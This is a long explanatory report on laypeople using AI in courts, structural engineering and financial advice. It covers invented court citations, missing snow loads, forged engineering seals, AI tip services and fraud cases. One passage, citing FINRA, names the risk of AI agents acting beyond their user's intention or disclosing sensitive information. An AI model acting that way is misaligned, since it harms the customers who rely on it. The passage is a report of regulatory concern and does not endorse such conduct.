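Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, up from the 1,058 that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported for the start of June.

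Licensed lawyers were involved in 587 of the October entries, or 39 percent, and self-represented litigants accounted for nearly all the rest. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 rulings involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Lawyers handle more than four-fifths of federal cases, so an amateur is still much more likely to cite an invented decision in any given case. Lawyers know how to look up a citation and normally have the databases to do it, but most of the 587 presumably didn't check, so their knowledge of the field didn't help them.

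Courts can punish lawyers in more ways than they can punish self-represented litigants. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

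Judges are sometimes more lenient. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

Self-represented litigants have no licence to lose, but courts can still fine them. Courts have objected when some of them cited invented cases and swamped defendants with frivolous filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. A large fine could ruin an ordinary person, though a litigant with no money may not pay it.

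Software can catch many invented citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs in which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4 percent of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55 percent, which implies that about six in ten warnings were false alarms. Newer models should do better, but Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases will still be at a disadvantage.

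Invented citations are probably not the main reason that AI-drafted cases fail, though they attract a lot of attention because they are embarrassing and easy to prove. If Shah and Levy's sample is representative, roughly 26,000 federal complaints contained AI text in 2025, many times the number of rulings about invented material. A complaint with accurate citations still fails if it leaves out the facts that would support the claim.

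### Whether a lost case is better than none

The argument for letting amateurs use AI in court is that so many litigants lack a lawyer. Americans and American companies file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75 percent of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many defendants in eviction and debt cases never respond and lose by default. For them, even a mediocre AI-drafted answer is better than none, and it doesn't add a case to the court's list. The access argument is therefore strongest for defendants, but the growth in self-represented litigants in federal courts is almost entirely among plaintiffs.

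Some judges still welcome AI. Judge Michael Scudder of the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that it offers "great promise" for access to justice, according to TechSpot. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that another federal judge, Braswell, finds that AI makes self-represented cases easier to rule on. This is plausible, since a typed complaint with numbered paragraphs is easier to read than thirty handwritten pages.

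Other judges are losing patience. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota dismissed one case, complaining that the litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court", Law360 reports. In British Columbia, appeal judge Susan Griffin warned that courts can't give AI filings unlimited attention (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

These lawsuits also cost opponents money, because each side in the United States normally covers its own legal costs. A defendant can win easily and still lose thousands of dollars. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies describe lawsuits full of invented citations and arguments that courts rejected long ago. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over a former claimant's AI-assisted filings.

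Someone who would never have sued without AI and then loses has usually paid a $405 federal filing fee and lost a lot of time for nothing. Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even to people who lose. That seems right for someone with a real grievance who gets an official answer. The argument is less convincing if the judge dismisses the case on a technicality that the plaintiff never understands, and the benefit doesn't extend to the defendant who had to pay a lawyer.

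More cases can also mean more successful ones, even if the success rate doesn't improve. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. If most of the settlements compensated people for real wrongs, the extra filings may be worthwhile, because an early dismissal is fairly cheap. But companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the expense of fighting them, and court records rarely show which settlements were of that kind.

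Losing a case harms a plaintiff most when a lawyer could have won it. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 about opposing a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought a lawyer would have recovered something for her. A final dismissal usually prevents a plaintiff from bringing the same claim again.

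Dismissal rates alone can't distinguish this plaintiff from someone who never had a case. Researchers could ask experienced lawyers to read a random sample of dismissed AI-drafted complaints, interview the plaintiffs, and estimate how many had a claim worth bringing. If many did, the best remedy would be better drafting or a cheap review by a lawyer, like the $150 one in the Vermont guide. If few did, the plaintiffs and everyone they sued would have been better off if the chatbot had advised them not to file.

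## Engineering work and the licensed engineer's seal

A beam designed by an amateur can stay in a roof for decades, above people who don't know who designed it. For larger buildings in the United States, the law therefore usually requires two checks before construction starts. A licensed engineer seals the structural drawings and calculations, and the local building department reviews them before issuing a permit.

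### What the seal certifies

An engineer who seals a drawing vouches for how the work was done as well as for the result. According to *Professional Engineer Stamp Requirements for all 50 States* (Ellis, 2019), every US state treats the seal as a record that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, though each state defines "responsible charge" slightly differently. The definition from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional association, requires more than reviewing finished drawings. The engineer must take part "from conception to completion" and either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them.

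Engineers make many of the important decisions early, such as which loads to allow for and how much weight the soil can bear. A finished drawing shows the size of a beam but often not the reasons for it.

Engineers who seal work they didn't supervise are "plan stamping". PDH-Pro's *A Tough Lesson* describes a Kentucky case in which an engineer sealed a plan prepared by a drafting technician who worked for someone else. The engineer hadn't known about the project before being asked to sign. The penalty was a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course.

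An underqualified person with an AI agent could look for an engineer willing to do the same. They could also take small jobs that need no seal, or design products under the exemption for manufacturers.

### Small works

In much of the United States, a builder can frame an ordinary house without an engineer by following tables in the building code, which give, for example, the longest span for a floor joist of a given size. Queensland, Australia, registers engineers more strictly than most places, but it also exempts work that only follows a "prescriptive standard", according to the state's engineering board, BPEQ (2019). Using the tables requires little judgment, though someone has to notice when a building falls outside them.

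AI already helps with such jobs. A Seattle software engineer who became a building contractor made an AI-powered guide to 457 permit rules in 80 local jurisdictions (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle software engineer turned general contractor built an AI guide*). Each rule links to the city's own wording, so a homeowner can check it. The guide seems clearly useful because it makes people more likely to find out that they need a permit.

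In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (2026), the architect Stephen Gallagher gave 13 models sketches of a simple house and asked for a full set of construction drawings. Every model released before September 2026 made significant errors in the basic floor plan. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, produced a set that Gallagher considered good enough for a building permit.

But Opus 5.5 needed written comments and two rounds of marked-up corrections to reach that result. Its first draft had errors at the roof edges, and an amateur might well have submitted it. The test also covered only drawings, not structural calculations, and no building department reviewed the result.

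British law leaves structural design fairly open to amateurs. *Structural designs carried out by non engineer* points out that anyone there can use the title "structural engineer". The report comes from CROSS, a British scheme that collects safety concerns from people in the industry. It describes an architectural designer who used ordinary design software to size the beams for a home extension. The calculations didn't explain where the loads came from, so the engineer who took over couldn't check them. Some of the steel beams were four times as heavy as they needed to be, which wastes money and makes them more dangerous to install.

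CROSS also describes an unqualified designer who produced 40 pages of computer-aided calculations for one retaining wall. Even calculations that long can be wrong if a measurement is wrong. The bending force at the base of such a wall grows roughly with the cube of its height, so raising the retained soil from 1.1 to 1.2 metres increases the force by about 30 percent.

These reports don't mention AI, and similar ones keep appearing. CROSS's *'Design' for alterations to a dwelling carried out by an unsuitable person* (August 2026) covers the removal of a load-bearing wall. Unqualified people were evidently designing structures with software before AI agents existed. Agents remove the need to learn the software, so more unqualified people will probably do this, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

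Building officials catch some mistakes. The Institution of Civil Engineers describes one who noticed a recurring calculation error in 2016, caused by a flaw in the design software. However, CROSS's *Report 1236* warns against relying too much on officials' approval. A draft code of conduct for British building inspectors bars them from design work, including advising a client on how to fix a bad design.

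### Products designed inside a company

A reasonable argument supports the industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's unlicensed employees design its products. A pump maker can run fifty pumps until they break, but nobody can load a house until it collapses to test the beams. The manufacturer also pays damages if a pump injures someone.

The argument depends on the company having some engineering knowledge, testing equipment, and money to lose. A founder who uses an agent to design a space heater may have none of these, and could probably still use the exemption in many states. Startups already want such customers. The Toronto company Blueprint raised C$1.4 million to help "anyone" turn prompts into hardware prototypes, according to BetaKit's *A16z-backed Blueprint raises $1.4 million CAD to bring vibe coding to hardware* (Trevor Nichols, 2026). A prototype on a desk harms few people,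 and a heater offered for sale would still have to comply with product-safety law.

Queensland has no such exemption. Engineers there must register even if they work only for their own employer, unless a registered engineer directly supervises them, according to Queensland Rail's *Fact Sheet About Engineering Registration Requirements in Queensland*. An audit reported in BPEQ's *Legal Update* (2025) found no unregistered engineers working without that supervision. This is reassuring about engineers, but such an audit would probably miss a founder who had never claimed to be one.

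There is almost no public evidence on whether AI-designed products from exempt newcomers are good or bad. A company doesn't have to disclose who or what designed its heater, and outsiders might not ask until a customer is injured and hires a lawyer.

### A missing snow load

AI used to be seriously weak at calculation. Dowell and Shajihan, engineers at San Diego State University, wrote in STRUCTURE magazine that GPT-5 often got structural problems wrong, sometimes including ones it had already solved correctly.

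In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) largely fixed this by having other software check the AI's designs. The AI proposes a structure, and an engineering program calculates its stresses and how far it bends. A checker then compares the results with the building code's limits, which might let a beam sag by at most 1/250 of its length. If the design fails, the AI receives the size of each violation and a suggested fix, such as a deeper beam, and tries again up to ten times.

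In tests on 44 cases, the system raised compliance with the code from 56.8 to 98.6 percent. Swapping the underlying AI model made no detectable difference, so the checker probably accounts for most of the improvement. The system has a plain-language interface for non-experts.

Before calculating, the system shows the user the structure's dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. The user should then be able to spot where the AI has misread the request, but can't spot that a load is missing if they don't know about it.

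Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to size a 6-metre roof beam that rests on a wall at each end (engineers call this "simply supported") and carries 5 kilonewtons per metre. The bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle. With load *w* and length *L*, it is:

*wL*²/8 = 5 × 6²/8 = 22.5 kNm

The arithmetic is correct, but the homeowner's load figure left out snow, which could add 3 kilonewtons per metre. With that load included, the peak bending moment would be 8 × 6²/8 = 36 kNm, or 60 percent higher.

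Designers include a safety margin, but the omitted snow load could use up all of it. If the agent chose a beam with 1.5 times the calculated strength, the beam could resist 33.75 kNm, less than the 36 kNm it needs to. It might hold through several mild winters and fail in the first very heavy snowfall. A checker would approve the beam because every number in the calculation follows correctly from the load entered.

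This is an omission error, and a good agent could often prevent it by asking what the beam is for and where the house is. The agent is less likely to find out that the taller house next door makes snow drift onto this roof, which an engineer would see on a site visit. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on design tasks that reviewers had checked for missing details, but nobody checks a homeowner's request this way.

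Professionals also overlook structural loads. The Institution of Civil Engineers describes an offshore mast whose top section failed. The person who reported the failure was concerned that the designers had allowed for wind on that section but not for waves.

### Case 24-02

NSPE's ethics board considered AI-assisted design in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor and draft reviewer had retired. Engineer A used one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a second, unfamiliar one to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

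Engineer A checked the report carefully against journal articles but only skimmed the plans. The client then found that dimensions didn't line up and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board found nothing wrong in principle with using AI for either task. It called the report partly ethical because Engineer A had checked it well but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board considered it unethical for Engineer A to seal the plans without maintaining responsible charge.

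Some of the board's reasoning is weak. It treated uploading the client's data to open-source AI software as practically the same as publishing the data, but "open source" means the software's code is public, not the data users enter. The board also argued that the AI's contribution in this case warranted disclosure, then concluded that engineers have no general duty to tell clients about their use of AI.

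The board is more convincing when it compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the suggestions and understand the result before accepting it. An engineer who directs an agent from the start can do this. If a client brought finished AI plans, the engineer would have to go back through the design decisions, and the client might save much less than expected.

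The opinion also cites an earlier case about an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised with the line "never designed a highway before? No problem". The engineer then began offering design and construction services without any experience in them, and the board found this unethical. The CD-ROM's buyer, though licensed, is closer to the newcomers that AI might bring in than Engineer A, who was competent but careless with the plans.

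### What the boards have said since

State licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) calls AI a tool and says that engineers shouldn't use it for projects where they lack established competence.

North Carolina's state board went further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the AI and be able to reproduce its output without AI, and they should keep records of inputs and calculations. These guidelines are the most useful of the American rules for catching a missing snow load, because they make the engineer responsible for the list of loads as well as the arithmetic.

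In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a position statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, that calls for independent checks of AI output. The statement is not yet law in Idaho. The cover letter in the board's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reports a "noticeable increase" across the country in AI-generated plans and technical analyses, but gives no figures. Canadian regulators have issued similar guidance, including APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) in Alberta and PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in Newfoundland and Labrador.

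*Calculation models*, from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, says that a second AI can't take the place of a competent, professionally qualified person, who must check the work and accept responsibility for it. For road structures that need an independent check, the checker shouldn't use the AI model used in the design, or any tool built on it, because the same mistake could be missed both times.

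All this guidance is for people who already have a licence. The homeowner with the roof beam has no reason to read it.

### Stamps for sale

Someone with a full set of AI-drawn plans may need only a seal to get a permit, and there is a market for seals. *Protect the Public & Be Aware*, from Oregon's engineering board (OSBEELS), describes complaints about members of the public and contractors who already have plans and hire an "engineer" on a freelance website to stamp them.

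The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* reports a significant rise in the misuse of engineers' seals and registration numbers, and names the websites Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, the board traced the misuse of three engineers' seals to someone in Bangladesh. Canadian regulators call sellers of such seals "stamp mills", according to APEGS, Saskatchewan's regulator. In Alberta, APEGA has received more reports of stamp misuse since late 2025, and Ontario's regulator has increased its prosecutions, according to Engineers Canada (2026).

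Pal Mann, the head of Nova Scotia's engineering regulator, told Engineers Canada that digital and remote work had made seals easier to forge. The regulators don't blame AI. Boards in Oregon and Maryland say forgery has been a trend for several years, so it probably started before agents could draw usable plans. But people who can get plans from an agent for a few dollars have more reason to buy a fake stamp than people who had to pay an engineer for the plans anyway.

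People also still forge seals without AI. In Oklahoma, a firm submitted plans for a public bathing facility under the seal of an engineer who had left the firm in 2023 and had not worked on the plans. The state board proposed fines of $20,000 each for the firm and Earnest Isch, who had no current engineering licence, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026).

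No published disciplinary case from 2025 or 2026 seems to involve a licensed engineer who sealed AI-made plans without supervising the work. Such cases may be rare, but they would also be hard to find, because a drawing doesn't show who made the decisions behind it. The Oklahoma board learned that an engineer's seal had been misused because the engineer complained. An engineer who stamps AI plans for a fee won't complain, and neither will the customer unless something goes wrong.

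Boards could look for these cases by picking sealed plans at random and asking the engineer who sealed each one to explain the loads and produce the working records. An engineer who had supervised the work could do this fairly easily.

### Able to check, and actually checking

Researchers who build AI design systems usually keep an engineer's signature as the last step. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) argues that because certification carries personal legal liability, an engineer can't delegate it to a machine, however accurate. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) likewise leaves ultimate accountability with the engineer who submits the design.

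Liability gives an injured person someone to sue, but it makes the building safer only if it leads the engineer to check the design. An engineer who has never worked on roofs may read every page and still miss an error in the snow load, and an expert on snow won't catch it either without checking the loads. A forged seal doesn't even give the injured person an engineer to sue, because the one named on it has never seen the plans.

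Cheap AI drawings push engineers to spend less time checking each design. Suppose an engineer seals 20 AI-designed houses in a 40-hour week and charges $200 for each. That brings in $4,000 and leaves two hours per house. Two hours may be enough to check the arithmetic, which software already does well, but not to visit the site and see the taller house next door. An engineer who did visit would have to charge more, and customers have little reason to pay more when both engineers' seals look the same.

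Engineers could also become less able to check the work. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that firms may deskill young engineers by giving AI the work that graduates used to learn from. It suggests keeping these tools from the most junior staff until they have shown they understand the process themselves. This costs a firm money now, and the main benefit comes years later, when those graduates are signing off on designs.

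## Financial advice and money management by unregistered newcomers

Unlike an engineer who seals drawings, someone who emails stock tips to ten thousand paying subscribers may not need a licence or any other permission. US law mainly regulates people who advise particular clients or handle their money, so newcomers with AI agents can do a lot without registering.

### Who has to register

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Advisers normally have to register before they start. Someone who recommends a stock to a relative isn't an adviser if they receive no compensation for it.

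The Act excludes publishers of "bona fide" financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court read this exclusion broadly in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept selling investment newsletters, one with up to 19,000 subscribers. The Court allowed this because the newsletters gave every reader the same advice. It took "bona fide" to mean that the publication was genuine, whatever the publisher's past. Lowe did not contest a lower court's ban on a telephone hotline for personal advice.

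The legal exclusion that lets a convicted fraudster sell stock tips should also cover an amateur whose AI agent writes them. In 2024 a federal court applied it to Seeking Alpha, a subscription site for stock analysis. But Greenberg Traurig's *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration* explains that a protected publication shouldn't contain false or misleading information or tout securities in which the publisher has an interest. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* warns that operators of auto-trading platforms and sellers of model portfolios could still be giving regulated advice.

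AI makes it easier for a newsletter publisher to start giving personal financial advice by accident. In 1985, a publisher with thousands of readers couldn't tailor advice to each of them. An agent can ask every subscriber about their age, savings and debts, then write ten thousand different letters overnight. The publisher would probably have to register, but might still think of the business as a newsletter.

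The meaning of "compensation" is also less settled now. The SEC has long held that expecting a share of profits counts as compensation. But in February 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a finding of liability because courts must interpret the definition themselves, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026). A newcomer who trades for friends in the hope of a share of the profits may now have a somewhat better argument for not registering.

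Advisers register with either the SEC or a state, depending mainly on how much money they manage, according to the exam-study site CertFuel. The dividing line is roughly $100 million, so most newcomers deal with a state. State definitions of an adviser can be broader than the federal one; the Illinois statute *815 ILCS 5/2.11*, for example, expressly covers financial planners who give investment advice as part of other services. Some small advisers who work through websites can register with the SEC instead, but in April the SEC announced plans to cancel registrations that relied on an outdated version of this exemption, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Targets Outdated Internet Advisers for Registration Purge* (2026).

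### Britain's middle category

In Britain, anyone may give general guidance that explains the options, but a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to recommend an investment to a particular client. British law also exempts publications, but generally not those whose main purpose is to give investment tips, so Lowe's newsletters would have been less likely to be exempt in Britain.

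Since 6 April 2026, the FCA has allowed a middle category called "targeted support". Firms can make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics, according to Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* (2026). A pension company might suggest a fund to all customers in their fifties who hold large amounts of cash, without examining each person's finances. *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (Purkess, 2025) reports that the company must have reasonable grounds to expect the suggestion to leave those customers better off.

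Targeted support could eventually reach many people who don't have an adviser, with one estimate of at least 18 million users within a decade (Baxter, 2025, *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026*). But only seven firms had applied by 26 March (Penningtons, 2026, *Rethinking investor engagement*). It also isn't a shortcut for amateurs, since firms need a new regulatory permission (Lovegrove, *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22*). The FCA is also consulting on a simplified form of full advice (Transact, 2026, *FCA CP26/10 Simplifying the Pensions and Investment Advice Rules*).

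### A trader, a tipster and a small firm

Someone who lets an AI agent trade their own money doesn't have to register, though the laws against fraud and market manipulation still apply. Some US brokers now let customers connect agents from other companies to their accounts. In a June letter to the SEC, seven members of Congress pointed out that, in their disclosures, these brokers say they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these agents" (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The members asked whether using an agent reduces the broker's duties to the customer. If an agent misreads an instruction and loses money, the customer may have trouble recovering it.

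A person who sells AI-made signals can often rely on the publisher exclusion if every subscriber gets the same signals. Sellers lose that protection when they tailor portfolios to individual clients or take control of their accounts. Those who pool customers' money to trade futures also come under another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

A small firm that registers has the most duties. It must put its clients' interests first, and if it registers with the SEC, it also needs written compliance procedures and a compliance officer. An AI agent can write the procedures, but it may leave out a rule that the founder has never heard of, as Purolea's agent apparently did. For example, if the founder asks clients for their brokerage passwords so that an agent can place trades, and those passwords also allow withdrawals, the firm may legally have custody of the clients'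 money. Custody requires extra safeguards and checks that the procedures might not mention.

Established firms aren't setting a great example. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that advisory firms use AI more than ever but few have clear policies on human oversight. The SEC's investment management director has told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

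The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, first discussed AI agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks it lists include agents that act beyond the user's intention or disclose sensitive information, as Deschamps Marquis notes in *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*. FINRA also reminded firms that their existing obligations cover generative AI. These warnings concern risks at brokers and barely cover amateurs.

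### Fake advisers with fake AI

The SEC has brought many cases involving "AI" investing since late 2025, but most allege plain theft. In December 2025 it sued seven companies over WhatsApp investment clubs that took about $14 million. Each club had a "professor" who commented on the markets and an "assistant" who chatted with members. The clubs sent trading tips and falsely claimed they came from AI "signals", according to The Hacker News' *SEC Files Charges Over $14 Million* (2025). The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms defrauding investors* calls the same tips "AI-generated", which repeats the fraudsters' claim as fact. The clubs apparently advertised with deepfake videos of well-known financiers, so AI may have helped with the marketing but not the investing.

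The cases have continued throughout 2026:

| Alleged scheme | Amount | AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas man's crypto fund (May) | $12 million | A trading bot |
| A platform whose promoters posed as Raymond James and Citadel Securities advisers (October) | $12.5 million from over 300 people | Trading signals that never existed |
| BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange (October) | Over $130 million | A sham AI trading platform |

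*SEC Says AI Crypto Trading Bot Was $12M Ponzi Scheme* (Corso, 2026) reports the first case, *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) the second, and *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) the third. BG Wealth allegedly promised returns of 60 percent a month, which would turn $1,000 into about $281,000 in a year. Although such returns are plainly implausible, the SEC says the scheme deceived tens of thousands of investors.

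Many fake advisers file official government forms. Some advisers to private funds don't have to register, and can appear in the SEC's public database by submitting a form, without approval. In November 2025 the SEC charged six firms with lying on this form. One firm's address was a jewellery shop in a strip mall, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026). In June a court entered a default judgment against another purported adviser, AI Financial Education Foundation, over false statements in its form, the SEC (2026) reports.

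The agency then named 38 alleged fake advisers in August, listed in *SEC Fake Advisors* (2026). In November it sued eight more entities, which allegedly took at least $37 million from over 1,500 people by replacing one fake advisory firm with another about every six months (Romero, 2026, *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme*).

None of these cases involves an underqualified person trying to do the job with AI. The people in them are accused of fraud, not of giving bad advice through ignorance, and better training would only have made them more convincing.

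### Why real cases are hard to find

No published enforcement case from 2025 or 2026 seems to involve an unqualified person who actually used AI to advise clients or manage their money and did it badly. A few may have gone unnoticed, because state regulators oversee most small advisers and state cases get less publicity. But there are better reasons to expect few cases even if the practice is common.

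Complaints against newcomers may not mention AI, because using it isn't an offence. Tipsters who qualify as publishers don't register, and traders who lose their own money have nobody to report to. Regulators usually act when money disappears or someone lies about it. In July the CFTC sued an unregistered fund operator in North Carolina who had allegedly raised over $14 million and invented profits to hide trading losses of more than $8.6 million, according to Orrick's *CFTC charges commodity pool operator with $14M fraud and ‘Ponzi-like’ scheme* (2026). An equally bad trader who reported the losses honestly might never have attracted attention. The case doesn't involve AI, but the alleged scheme had been running since at least March 2022, which suggests how long an unregistered newcomer can operate.

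Poor investment advice is also very hard to distinguish from bad luck, whereas a contaminated tablet or a collapsed roof is much better evidence of incompetence. Suppose a tipster's picks trail the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and luck typically moves each year's result by 10 points in either direction. A subscriber would need (2 × 10 / 2)², or 100, years of results for the shortfall to be twice its standard error, a common statistical threshold.

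Nobody seems to have counted how many people AI has brought into this field either. Regulators could survey new state-registered advisers, asking whether an agent wrote their filings and whether they would have started the business without it. This survey would miss the tipsters, who are probably the larger group because they don't have to register.

### How good the advice is

Ordinary AI financial advice is fairly good. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts about their finances and kept 952 usable responses (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026). They then simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives, with realistic pay, job losses and market returns.

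Many real people of all ages have little saved, whereas nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30. They also held diversified stock funds instead of individual stocks or crypto, and reduced the share of their portfolios in stocks after 45. The advice had flaws: it relied on round numbers, let portfolios drift, and told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. Newer and rival models gave similar results.

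Prompts from people with high financial literacy still led to about 5 percent more wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with low literacy. This penalty is modest compared with the one for patients who consult chatbots, perhaps because the advice to save more and buy an index fund suits many people.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious weakness. The study used 800 real US households in which the same person was asked in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. Seven current models recommended a share of stocks for each household twice, once with each answer and all other details unchanged. When the two answers differed, the recommended share changed by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

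People's answers to such questions are unreliable. In the full survey, 41 percent chose a different answer two years later. Statisticians can allow for this by estimating a client's true attitude as:

*m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − *R*²)/(1 − *R*²)

Here *x* is the client's answer and *m* is the answer that their age, wealth and other facts would predict. The correlation between the two years' answers, ρ, was 0.47, and the facts explained 21% of the variation in answers (*R*² = 0.21). So λ is (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If the facts predict a 2 on the four-level scale and the client says 4, the best estimate is about 2.7. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that this discount would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

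Some people really did change their minds, especially with the 2008 crisis falling between the two surveys. But a separate test, with answers six months apart and no crisis, produced similar swings. An easier remedy is to ask one clarifying question, which in a scripted test cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer. Agents could do this routinely, and a newcomer who knew about the problem could tell them to.

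*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models give too little weight to a client's capacity for risk, which depends on income and how soon they need the money. Someone who enjoys risk but needs a house deposit next spring shouldn't put it all in stocks. A trained adviser would normally check the client's capacity for risk, but a newcomer might pass on the model's answer because it matches what the client said they wanted.

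Human advisers are an imperfect standard, since research cited by Choukhmane and colleagues shows that they are often expensive, have conflicts of interest and sometimes give poor advice. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, only 9 percent of UK consumers use traditional advice. About 26 percent trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, though few realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply.

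This is a strong argument for letting people ask an AI about their own savings. It is a much weaker argument for tipsters, because their subscribers can get the same index-fund advice from a chatbot without paying a middleman. Tipsters usually sell stock picks, and there is less reason to think AI helps with those. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that leading commercial models' stock ratings largely agreed with professional analysts' ratings, even when the researchers removed the analysts' ratings from the reports. Subscribers may be paying for opinions that analysts have already published. A small registered firm has a better case than a tipster if AI lets it serve clients whom other advisers turn away and someone there knows enough to ask about the house deposit.

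### When many people get the same advice

Bad stock tips can hurt people who never followed them. If 5,000 subscribers to a tip service each put $2,000 into a small company's stock on the same morning, they may place $10 million of orders for a stock that normally trades $1 million a day. The price jumps, and other investors who buy at the inflated price share the losses when it falls back. This can happen without AI, but AI lets one person run many tip services, and unrelated services may recommend the same stock if they use similar models.

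Independent mistakes largely cancel out across a big market. With 10,000 investors, the average error is about 1 percent of a typical individual's error. But if every pair of investors' errors has a correlation of *c*, the average error can't fall below √*c* times a typical individual's error, however many investors there are. If *c* is 0.2, that minimum is about 45 percent.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated market. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When the agents received misleading information, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the asset's true value as they did in a market with only random traders. However, the simulation had just one asset and simplified trading, and real investors might spot the mispricing and trade against it.

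*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites reports in which the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and others identify correlated behaviour as a threat to financial stability. These are mostly warnings about what could happen, and no market crash has yet been traced to amateurs following AI advice.

Choukhmane and colleagues' results are mixed on whether AI advice would feed a market panic. Someone who holds a diversified fund and leaves it alone doesn't sell in a panic. But when prompts mentioned economic uncertainty, GPT-5.2 advised people to save more and hold less stock. In a crash, millions of worried people might ask at once and all receive that advice. Registering more newcomers wouldn't prevent this, because professionals and people managing their own savings use the same models.

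The danger is more plausible for small stocks and crypto than for the market as a whole, where amateurs hold a limited share of the money. Brokers that let customers connect AI agents could provide much better evidence by comparing those accounts' orders with everyone else's on days when prices fall sharply.

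## Whether inspectors can keep up

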